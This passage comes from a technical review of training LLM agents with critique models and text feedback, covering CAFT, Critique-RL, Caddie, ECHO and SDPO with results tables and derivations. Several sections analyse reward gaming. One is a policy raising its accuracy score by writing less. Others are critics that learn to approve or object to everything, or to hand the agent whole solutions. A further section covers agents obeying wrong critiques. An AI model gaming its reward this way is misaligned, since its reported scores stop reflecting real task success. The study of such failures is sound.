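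Training the critique model along with the policy helped keep it useful. When Wu and colleagues froze it in the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The share stayed above 39% when they kept training it. The final difference on HumanEval was small, at 92.1% against 93.3%, or about two of its 164 problems.

In the biographies, freezing the critique model led to a failure that wasn't visible in the main score, the percentage of facts that were correct. The policy reached 82.5%, slightly better than the 81.7% with a critique model that kept training, but it did so by writing less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy whose critique model kept training gave 21.6.

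RLAC depends on a validator that can reliably check whatever the critique model proposes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% before training. A validator can run a new test case or check many factual claims against Wikipedia, but neither method shows whether a patch is readable. Using a judge model as the validator would bring back the biases RLAC is meant to avoid. The main experiments covered single outputs, not long tasks with tools, where checking a proposed flaw might require restoring the environment to an earlier state.

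## Learning from written critiques

RLAC's critique model writes out each flaw it suspects, but the policy learns only whether it won or lost. Trainers can also use the written critiques to train the agent, the critique model, or both. Reflexion and Self-Refine, both from 2023, trained neither and only put the critique in the model's context for its next attempt or revision.

### How one wrong turn becomes a training example

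*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng et al., 2026) trains the agent with Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The agent, called the student, attempts each task 16 times. An expert model then reads every turn and labels it correct or incorrect. For each incorrect turn, it also writes a critique and the action the student should have taken. The expert sees information that the student doesn't, including the reference actions, the grading criteria and, in customer-service tasks, what the simulated customer wants.

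Suppose the coding agent edits the right file and then says the bug is fixed without running the tests. The expert might write, "You have not run the failing test since your edit, so you don't know whether it passes", and give the command that runs the test. CAFT leaves the premature claim in the context and adds a fixed message saying that the last action was wrong and asking for an explanation and a new action. It then trains the student to write the critique followed by the command.

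On correct turns, the student trains to repeat its own action. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{(q,y)}w(q,y)\sum_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid q,y_{<j})$$

where $q$ is the context, $y$ is the target text, and $w$ is 1 for incorrect turns and 0.1 for correct ones. This is ordinary imitation learning, with no reward. After training, the agent works alone, and nobody interrupts it or asks it to explain its mistakes. CAFT can therefore help only if learning to explain a mistake makes the agent less likely to make it.

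Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of supervision on the same trajectories and expert annotations to find out which part of the example matters. They used four students, three Gemma 4 models and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. They trained each student on WebShop and on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, for a total of eight settings.

| Supervision on incorrect turns | Context | Target | Average success |
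|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | | | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | History without the mistake | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| Correction only | History, mistake and message | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| Critique only | History, mistake and message | Critique | 57.4% |
| Full CAFT | History, mistake and message | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by an average of 8.4 points before rounding. Most of the gain came from the critiques. Adding critiques to the correction-only version raised the score by about 7 points, while adding corrected actions to the critique-only version raised it by 2.1. Critiques alone beat corrections alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, even though the critique-only student was never trained to produce the corrected action. A critique can still imply the right action, as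 the one about the failing test does.

These averages depend heavily on one setting, Nemotron on WebShop, where action distillation scored 31.6% and full CAFT scored 58.9%. Without that setting, CAFT's average lead falls to 5.6 points, and the lead of critiques over corrections falls to 3.1. Critiques also make the targets longer. Because the loss sums over tokens, a mistake with a long critique affects the weights more than one with only a short corrected action. Training on equally long but uninformative text would show how much of the gain comes from length.

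### What the expert knows

The benefit depended on what the expert knew, so longer targets can't be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues repeated the τ²-bench experiment with the three smaller students and an expert that had no privileged information. Success fell by an average of 7.5 points, including 12.4 points for the smallest Gemma student and 2.6 for Nemotron. When the expert kept its privileged information, replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered success by only 2.7 points on average.

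The two small Gemma students reached 35.9% and 49.7% success with corrected actions alone from the informed expert, but only 34.2% and 44.7% with critiques and corrections from the expert that didn't know the task's requirements. Nemotron did better with the uninformed expert's critiques and corrections (57.7%) than with the informed expert's corrections alone (52.1%). Without privileged information, the expert may also have labelled different turns as mistakes and written different corrections, so the ablation measures the quality of the whole annotation, not just the critique.

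The expert doesn't have to be more capable than the student. Gemma 4 31B served as the expert throughout, and in two settings it was also the student. The expert and the student had the same weights, but the expert could see the requirements. Training on the expert's critiques raised the student's success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop.

Copying a stronger model's behaviour was much less reliable. After the three smaller students trained on WebShop trajectories from the expert, Gemma 4 31B, their success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% to between 15.0% and 19.1%. The expert scored 53.1%. The trained students kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had learned how the expert explored but not when it stopped.

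CAFT avoided this failure, but so did action distillation, which uses no critiques. Both methods train on situations the student reached by itself. On τ²-bench, copying the expert worked well and slightly beat CAFT for both small Gemma students. For those students, an equal mixture of the two kinds of data beat either kind alone. For Nemotron, CAFT alone was best.

These results suggest that a critique helps mainly because it applies facts the student lacked to a mistake the student makes. The student won't have those facts in its next task, so it has to learn something more general from them, such as which rule it tends to break.

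Zeng and colleagues also ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-bench, starting from the CAFT version of Nemotron. On held-out tasks, this run finished about 5 points above runs that started from the untrained model or from the copy of the expert. The run from the copy earned more reward in training than the run from the untrained model but did no better on held-out tasks. This comparison used only one model. Repeating CAFT on new trajectories raised WebShop success by another 5.3 points on average. On τ²-bench, it helped the two small Gemma students but lowered the score of the model that taught itself from 69.4% to 65.4%.

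### Teaching a model to criticise

If developers can't train the agent, for example because it is too large or another company runs it, they can still train a smaller model to advise it. That model has to work without privileged information such as a reference solution, since nobody has one for a real customer's problem.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critique model by imitation. A group of prompted language models, which are allowed to see the reference actions, annotates every action in 2,500 customer-service trajectories with a verdict and an explanation. An action is valid only if it makes no unsupported assumption, breaks no rule and uses the right tool. The critique model learns to reproduce these annotations from what the agent could see at that moment. It then checks each new action before the agent carries it out, so it can, for example, stop a refund for the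 wrong item.

Saeidi and colleagues measured both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, adding a critique model with 8 billion weights raised the chance of four successes from 11.5% to 19.5%, while single-attempt success fell from 31.7% to 30.4%. Prompting GPT-4.1, a much larger model, to do the same job gave worse results than using no critique model, with single-attempt success falling to 22.8% and the chance of four successes to 6.0%.

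Reinforcement learning can train a critique model without example critiques to imitate. The agent answers, the critique model criticises the answer, the agent revises it, and the critique model receives a reward that depends on the revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests three such rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first is 1 if the revision is correct. The second is the change in correctness from the original answer to the revision. The third is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

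A hypothetical example shows what these rewards encourage. Suppose 70% of the agent's original answers are right. When the critique model objects, the agent corrects 40% of the wrong answers and makes 30% of the right ones wrong. When the critique model approves, the agent keeps its answer.

| Critique model | Pay for a correct revision | Pay for the change | Pay for fixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
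| Approves everything | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Objects to everything | 0.61 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A model that tells right answers from wrong ones gets the highest reward in every column. A model that can't yet do this gets more reward by approving everything under the first two columns, which reward a correct revision and the change in correctness. Under the reward for fixing errors, it gets more by objecting to everything. The GSM8K runs followed this pattern. With either of the first two rewards, the critique model objected too rarely to correct many errors. The reward for fixing errors made it object too often, and it continued to turn right answers into wrong ones.

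Rewarding correct revisions had the same effect as rewarding the change in correctness. This is unsurprising because the two rewards differ only by the correctness of the original answer, which the critique can't alter. That difference acts as a baseline, so the two rewards have the same average gradient.

Critique-RL solves the problem by training in two stages. At first the critique model earns a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right:

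$$r_{\text{dis}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the judgment matches the verifier}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once the critique model can judge answers, a second stage of training also rewards it for helpful advice. The objective becomes $r_{\text{refine}}+\beta_1r_{\text{dis}}-\beta_2\mathrm{KL}$, where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 for a correct revision, $r_{\text{dis}}$ rewards correct judgements, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to where the first stage left it. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xi and colleagues report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others. The model critiques complete answers to reasoning problems, so these figures don't measure how well the method would work during a long task with tools.

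### Paying for an agent's later success

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) train a model called Caddie to critique agents partway through a task. They stop a trajectory at a random step and have the critique model write 16 critiques. An agent with frozen weights continues from that step once with each critique, and the critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent finally succeeds and 0 if it fails. They then update the critique model by comparing the 16 rewards, as in GRPO.

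Trainers also use continuations to estimate the value of a step, but this method uses them to estimate the value of a critique. Testing a critique with one continuation is noisy, but using five gave similar final results. The method needs no labels for right and wrong steps, but it does need an environment that can return to an earlier state, and each sampled step requires 16 continuations to the end of the task.

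At test time, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. The table gives success rates for a frozen Qwen3-4B agent on ALFWorld and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages. Caddie has the same number of weights as the agent.

| Source of advice | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
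| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The gains from training the agent and training the critique model were cumulative. With supplied passages, training only the agent with reinforcement learning levelled off at 49.7%. A critique model trained to advise the improved agent raised the figure to 63.6%.

A critique model rewarded only for the agent's success can learn to solve the task itself. If a task needs no tools, the critique model may get the highest reward by writing out the whole solution for the agent to copy. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks whose solutions require further interaction with an environment. Critique-RL's separate reward for judgment wouldn't remove this incentive, because a copied solution also makes the revision correct.

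### When the critique model falls behind

Advice that helps a weak agent can be useless to a stronger one. In Caddie's tests on DeepDive, a benchmark of questions that require web search, a small agent gained most from advice to search for more evidence, while a larger one gained most from advice to stop searching and answer. If an agent's needs change in this way during training, a fixed critique model may keep giving it the earlier advice after that advice has stopped being useful, a problem called staleness.

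*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether an agent's errors change during training. The researchers collected failed attempts at the same test tasks from early, middle and late checkpoints of a Qwen3-4B agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure, and the researchers mapped the descriptions by similarity of meaning. The most common causes shifted clearly between phases on WebShop and the search benchmark DeepSearch. They also shifted on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but the phases overlapped more.

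Their method, ECHO, trains the critique model alongside the agent. The agent makes an initial attempt, which receives a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critique model sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The agent then tries the task again with each critique, and the new attempts receive scores $s_r$. GRPO updates the agent on these new scores and the critique model on a reward for improvement:

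$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}$$

where $\eta=0.1$. Improving a score from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while improving one from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05. However, all eight critiques in a group concern the same initial attempt, so subtracting the group mean removes $s_o$ from the calculation. What remains is extra emphasis on new scores close to 1. If the new scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the step from 0.9 to 1 makes up 20% of their range, but 39% of the range of the rewards. With scores of only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation removes even this effect. Li and colleagues tested the formula on the two benchmarks with graded scores, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Replacing it with the plain difference $s_r-s_o$ cost the Qwen3-4B agent 3.3 and 4.3 points.

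| Average score on four benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without critiques | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| ECHO with a frozen critique model | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| ECHO | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ECHO took 11% to 25% more training time than GRPO. Its largest gain was on DeepSearch, where Qwen3-4B rose from 33.3 to 47.3. Freezing the critique model lowered scores most on ScienceWorld, where Qwen3-4B scored 68.6, compared with 79.1 for plain GRPO and 82.9 for full ECHO.

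These averages don't isolate the effect of staleness, because ECHO's critique model starts as an ordinary language model, and freezing it at the start also keeps it from learning to write useful critiques. A cleaner test would train a critique model on an early version of the agent, freeze it, and measure how much it helps later versions. The training curves are closer to such a test. On WebShop, the run with the frozen model did well early on, then improved more slowly until full ECHO overtook it. RLAC's frozen critique model likewise became worse at exposing real errors.

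The critiques in ECHO became more specific as the agent trained. Early in training on WebShop, 62% offered general guidance and 13% identified a precise error or decision. Late in training, the shares were 9% and 42%. At the late checkpoints, a second attempt with a critique scored 7.5 points higher than the original, while one without a critique scored 0.2 points higher, so the benefit came from the critique and not just from trying again.

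A fixed critique model can still help an agent stronger than the one it trained with. Caddie, which trained with a 4-billion-weight agent, raised the much stronger Kimi K3's success rate on MuSiQue from 38.6% to 51.0% when the passages were supplied. With Wikipedia search, it improved three agents it hadn't trained with by 0.8 to 6.2 points. How quickly the advice goes stale seems to depend on whether the new agent shares the old one's weaknesses. A developer can check whether the advice still helps by comparing success with and without the critique model at successive checkpoints.

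### Text, scores and both

A critique model can also give a score, and then trainers have to decide which output to use. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-RRM, which reads a complete trajectory and returns its reasoning, a critique and a score from 0 to 1. It doesn't see the correct answer. It learned the format from 28,000 trajectories annotated by a larger model and was then trained with GRPO on 90,000 more.

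Fan and colleagues used its critiques and scores in three ways. In the first, a Qwen3-8B agent read the critique and tried again, without further training. In the second, they trained the agent by GRPO using only the score, with a reward of answer correctness plus 0.3 times the score. In the third, they used both signals. The agent made an initial attempt and then a revision guided by the critique, and GRPO compared the initial and revised attempts at each task as one group, using the same combined reward. The agent trained with both signals received no critiques at test time.

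| Agent | GAIA, text only | WebWalkerQA | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 29.0% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 46.7% |
| Text alone, untrained | 25.2% | 35.5% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| Trained on correctness | 34.0% | 43.5% | 61.6% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained with the score | 36.9% | 45.3% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 53.3% |
| Trained with both | 43.7% | 46.2% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 60.0% |

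WebWalkerQA tests web navigation, Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that require several facts, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Using both signals gave the best result on every benchmark in the table except 2Wiki, where the score alone was ahead by 0.2 points. The improvement over the score alone was 6.8 points on GAIA but only 0.9 on WebWalkerQA. The 6.7-point improvement on AIME amounts to two of 30 problems.

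The table can't show whether text or scores are the better training signal, because the agent that used only text was never trained. That agent's results show only that Agent-RRM's critiques help an agent revise. The fair baseline for the score is training on correctness, and using the score improved all five results over that baseline. When Fan and colleagues varied the score's weight, performance on AIME and a search benchmark levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5.

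The combined method also uses twice as many attempts per task as the score-only method, so larger groups may account for some of its advantage. Training an agent on critique-guided revisions, with a reward only for correct answers, would show what the text contributes. Training another on second attempts made without critiques would show the effect of the extra attempts.

### Obeying a wrong critique

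If training rewards agents for using criticism, they may learn to accept it even when it is wrong. A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Let $D$ be the share of all actions that are wrong and that the critique model rejects, and let $F$ be the share that are right but that it also rejects. If the agent revises a rejected action with probability $o$, the share of right actions changes by

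$$\Delta=o\,(gD-bF)$$

where $g$ is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong action and $b$ is the chance that it spoils a right one. Obedience, $o$, makes the effect larger, but the critique model's accuracy largely determines whether the effect is good or bad.

CAST provides some of these numbers. Of all the actions that GPT-4.1 judged, 46.8% were correct but rejected and 24.0% were correct and accepted. It therefore rejected about two thirds of the correct actions, which explains how its advice could lower the agent's success. CAST's 4-billion-parameter critique model rejected 18% of the correct actions. The formula does not count the turns that agents also waste on needless revisions.

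Saeidi and colleagues also trained agents to work with their critique model, using successful trajectories that included its feedback. When the critique model objected to an action, the trained agents kept the action about half as often as untrained ones. The training data probably contained few examples where the agent was right to keep its action, because the agent had to revise a rejected action until the critique model accepted it.

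The agents that followed advice more closely did not always benefit from it. On retail tasks, which they were trained on, advice made both agents less consistent. Adding the critique model raised the trained 4-billion-weight agent's single-attempt success from 26.1% to 28.3%, but cut its chance of succeeding in all four attempts from 16.5% to 9.6%. For the 8-billion-weight agent, that chance fell from 14.8% to 13.0%. Advice helped the larger agent on airline tasks, which were not part of the training, raising its single-attempt success from 9.5% to 20.5% and its chance of four successes from 6.0% to 12.0%.

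Agents can follow bad advice even when they haven't been trained to follow advice. Polezhaev and colleagues tested a frozen Qwen3.8-27B agent on 20 airline tasks with advice from several critique models. Without advice, the agent succeeded 74.4% of the time. Its success rate fell to 62.5% with advice from a prompted Kimi K3 and to 49.4% with advice from Agent-RRM, though Agent-RRM was built to judge finished attempts, not to give advice during them. With advice from Caddie, the agent succeeded 75.6% or 78.1% of the time, depending on the version. But on DeepDive, one version of Caddie lowered the same agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

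ECHO, by contrast, offers evidence that following critiques more closely was useful. A separate judge model found that the agent's second attempts on WebShop fixed the problem named in the critique 75% of the time early in training and 95% late in training, and the improvement from critiques grew over the same period. ECHO also has a safeguard that CAST lacks: it rewards the agent for the score of the new attempt rather than for agreeing with the critique, so an agent that follows bad advice and fails can learn to ignore similar advice. It can learn this only if another attempt in the group does better. If every critique in the group is misleading in the same way, all the attempts may fail, leaving GRPO no difference in scores to learn from.

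CAFT avoids the problem during ordinary work because the agent receives no critiques after training. In conversation, though, the agent might explain and "correct" a sound action if a mistaken user objected to it. In the training data, the message that the last action was wrong always follows an action that the expert judged to be wrong, so the agent has seen no examples of mistaken objections.

Current evidence shows that agents often follow wrong critiques and that at least one kind of training makes them less likely to resist. The evidence doesn't show that training makes agents worse at telling good critiques from bad ones. To test this, a developer could give an agent equal numbers of true and false critiques before and after training, and compare how often it abandons wrong actions with how often it abandons right ones. An agent that has learned to use criticism will abandon wrong actions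 more often after training, but not right ones. If it abandons both more often, it has learned to obey.

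## Turning feedback into token-level targets

Self-distillation from feedback trains a model to match the token probabilities it produces when it has feedback on its answer in its prompt. The policy is the student, and the same model with the feedback is the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an algorithm called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Unlike CAFT, which trains an agent to write critiques, SDPO uses the feedback only to compute targets.

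### Re-scoring the same answer

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The trainer adds this feedback to the prompt, runs the model over the same answer without generating new text, and records the probability of each possible next token at every position. Most of the probabilities barely change, but the tokens that extend the range to n become less likely, even though the feedback contains no corrected code.

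Training then moves the student towards the teacher. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and feedback $f$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The stop-gradient, sg, treats the teacher's probabilities as constants during training. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student, which would teach the model to ignore feedback. The method adds one pass over existing text, which is much faster than generating a new answer. In practice, the teacher is a slowly updated average of recent policies, because training eventually diverged when the teacher always matched the current policy.

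### An advantage for every token

The loss contains no reward, but its gradient has the same form as the policy gradient. At one position, let $p_v$ be the student's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the teacher's. Because $q_v$ is a constant,

$$\nabla\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}=\sum_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,\nabla p_v+\sum_v\nabla p_v$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Replacing $\nabla p_v$ with $p_v\nabla\log p_v$ gives

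$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}\,\nabla\log p_v\right]$$

Reducing the loss is therefore a policy-gradient step with the advantage $A_v=\log(q_v/p_v)$.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The token's advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.6)=-1.79$; it would be zero if the two probabilities were equal. If there is only one alternative token, the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.9, so its advantage is $+0.81$. With a single weight for the log-odds and a learning rate of 1, as in the earlier GRPO example, one step lowers the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.45.

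GRPO would give the faulty token the same advantage as the sound ones. SDPO gives them different advantages, and it also assigns advantages to tokens the student didn't write, so it can indicate a replacement. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues kept only the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus one entry for the rest. With 20 tokens kept, a 1,000-token answer gets 21,000 advantages.

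These advantages measure disagreement with the teacher, which may differ from the effect on reward. Oh and colleagues' progress advantage has the same log-ratio form, but its numerator comes from a policy optimised by reinforcement learning. In SDPO, the numerator comes only from the model itself with feedback added to its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantages biased estimates of how to raise the expected reward. A test result affects the update only through what it adds to the teacher's prompt.

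The loss also leaves out how a token changes the states that follow. An early choice may lead to a long stretch where student and teacher disagree, but SDPO counts only the disagreement at the choice itself. Hübotter and colleagues added a term for these later effects and found no measurable gain.

### Results on programming problems

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. If any attempt at a problem passed, the teacher's prompt included a passing answer. Otherwise, it included the error output, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

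SDPO and GRPO were both evaluated on the problems they had trained on. Training used half of the tests for each problem, and the final evaluation used all of them. The comparison between the two methods is fair, but the scores don't show how well either would do on new problems. Because both methods trained on these problems, it isn't fair to compare their scores with the 40.5% that the paper quotes for Claude Sonnet 4 from the public leaderboard.

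Unlike GRPO, SDPO uses feedback and assigns credit to individual tokens. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer so that all its tokens got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and assigning credit more finely improved results further, so both differences contributed.

They also varied what the teacher's prompt contained.

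| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy by step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Passing answers | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error output and passing answers | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error output added almost nothing to the teacher's accuracy when passing answers were available, but it raised the student's by 5.7 points. One likely reason is that error output provides a signal on problems where no answer in the group passed. Including the original answer made the teacher more likely to repeat it. The teacher's new answers matched the original's test output 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the original was left out, and the student's entropy fell.

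Re-scoring the student's answers worked better than copying the teacher's. When Hübotter and colleagues had the teacher write new answers and trained the student on the successful ones, accuracy reached only 42.7%, even though this took twice as many generated answers.

The benefit depended on model size. SDPO clearly outperformed GRPO on the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly on the smaller ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on Qwen3-8B.

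### When there is only a pass or a fail

When an environment returns a score but no text, SDPO can still use a passing answer as feedback on the failed answers to the same question. The teacher is given the passing answer, and its probabilities for the tokens of a failed answer show where the two diverge. A passing answer serves as its own solution, which raises the probability of its tokens. If every attempt fails, there is no passing answer to give the teacher, so SDPO has the same problem as GRPO.

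Hübotter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions and on a task of choosing the right tool call. Unlike the programming test, these tests used separate questions for training and evaluation. They report an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Their table gives the highest accuracy each run reached within five hours of training, so it wouldn't show a later decline.

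| | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Materials | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 74.5% | 72.7% | 59.9% | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 80.9% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, GRPO | 56.7% | 63.3% | 55.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, SDPO | 80.0% | 66.1% | 52.8% | 79.1% | 62.1% |

Chemistry accounts for nearly all of SDPO's overall lead over GRPO. On the other four tasks, SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%. Tuning the settings separately for each model and task widened that gap to about 1 point. SDPO trailed on biology with both models.

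SDPO's answers were also about a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait I'm going in circles", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues tested only single answers and left long agent tasks to future work.

### Learning from a second attempt

The model can also revise its answer after reading the feedback, and the trainer can then make the model more likely to give that revision as its first answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many weights.

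Let $x_0$ be the original question, $y_0$ the first answer and $y_1$ the revision. The policy writes $y_1$ after reading the critique, but the update changes its probability given the question alone:

$$\big(R(y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)$$

The choice of baseline $b$ matters more than usual because good critiques can make nearly all the revisions pass. GRPO would normally set $b$ to the average reward of the revisions, so when every revision in a group passes, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. If each revision has a 95% chance of success, this happens in 66% of groups of eight, even if the policy's first answers succeed only 20% of the time. Song and colleagues call this gradient-signal collapse, and they set $b$ to the average reward of the first answers instead. In this example, a correct revision then gets an advantage of 0.8, which shrinks to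 zero only as the policy learns to succeed the first time.

Subtracting each first answer's own reward also avoids the collapse, but it adds noise. If the two rewards are independent in the example above, the variance of the advantage is about three times as large. This subtraction also gives no signal when both answers are correct, even if the policy usually fails on that question.

The revisions also come from a different distribution than first answers, because the model writes them with the critique in its prompt. To estimate the gradient of first-answer reward without bias, the trainer has to multiply each revision's gradient by the importance weight $\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the prompt with the critique. The weight is a product over tokens, so it can become tiny or enormous, and a few unusual revisions with large weights can dominate the update.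 If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004.

Song and colleagues left these weights out because training was unstable with them, even after clipping. Their proof that the first-answer baseline introduces no bias assumes the weights are included. Without them, the baseline also affects how strongly the policy imitates the revisions. In their experiments, the first-answer baseline without the weights still did better than using the average reward of the revisions as the baseline, and better than imitating only the correct revisions.

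### Learning to predict the feedback

Their other method trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer. It adds the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y)$, where $c$ is the critique, to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts. A critique gives the policy something to learn from every failure. With rewards alone, if only one answer in 1,000 earns a reward, even a rough estimate of the gradient in one direction takes on the order of 1,000 answers.

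Song and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that predicting critiques can change parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. They assume that the attempts keep coming from the untrained policy, and they do not prove that the changes raise the reward, so the evidence for that comes from their experiments. The table shows accuracy on first answers, with no critique available.

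| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

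The first three tasks are puzzles, and the last two are mathematics benchmarks. GRPO over two attempts gave the policy critiques during training but rewarded it for the total score, which the policy could raise by improving only its second answers. Its first answers were no better than those from GRPO with one attempt on two of the puzzles, but were far better on Binary Matrix. Both new methods also raised scores on two creative-writing benchmarks, where learning from revisions did best.

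The gains in mathematics were much smaller than on two of the puzzles. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge. In one Shortest Path example, the policy claimed that no route existed, the critique listed every cell of a valid route, and the revision followed it. The text of the critiques clearly helped, since replacing each one with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results. But the main comparison doesn't separate the value of criticism from that of a much stronger model's help, which SDPO did not have.

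### What self-distillation assumes

The feedback must be correct. Hübotter and colleagues removed one LiveCodeBench problem from their set of hard questions because rounding errors made its checker reject correct programs. If the checker rejects every answer in a group, GRPO makes no update, but SDPO would still learn from the false error message and could lower the probability of correct code.

The model must also be able to use the feedback. The weak results with Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that a small model may be unable to tell which tokens an error message implicates. Larger models can also fail at this. Tayal and colleagues describe models that receive accurate tool output but trace it to the wrong cause. For example, a coding agent might see a crash on line 80 and rewrite that line, even though the faulty value came from line 12.

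Even a teacher that understands the feedback may be no better than the student at continuing the student's partial answer. The teacher scores each token given what the student has already written, but it may be good only at solving the problem from the beginning. For example, the passing answer in the teacher's prompt might store the data in a variable called `rows`, while the student's half-finished program calls it `grid`. The teacher may then raise the probability of `rows`, which doesn't exist in the student's program.

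But the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to single hard questions, updating the model after each batch of attempts. The initial teacher never solved 15 of the 19 questions. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. The average time to a solution improved less, by a factor of about 1.2, and on several questions SDPO was slower.

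Finally, the teacher's preferences must still be useful when the feedback is no longer available. Suppose a coding agent faces many similar bug reports. Half the bugs are in file A and half are in file B, and the agent can search to find out which file has the bug. Feedback that names the file changes what the teacher prefers.

| Next action | Teacher, bug in A | Teacher, bug in B | Best student under the loss |
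|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 90% | 1% | 34% |
| Open B | 1% | 90% | 34% |
| Search first | 9% | 9% | 32% |

In each case, the teacher's advice is good for an agent that knows where the bug is, but the student can't tell the two cases apart. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities in the two cases. An agent that used to search first 80% of the time would learn to guess most of the time, and half of its guesses would be wrong.

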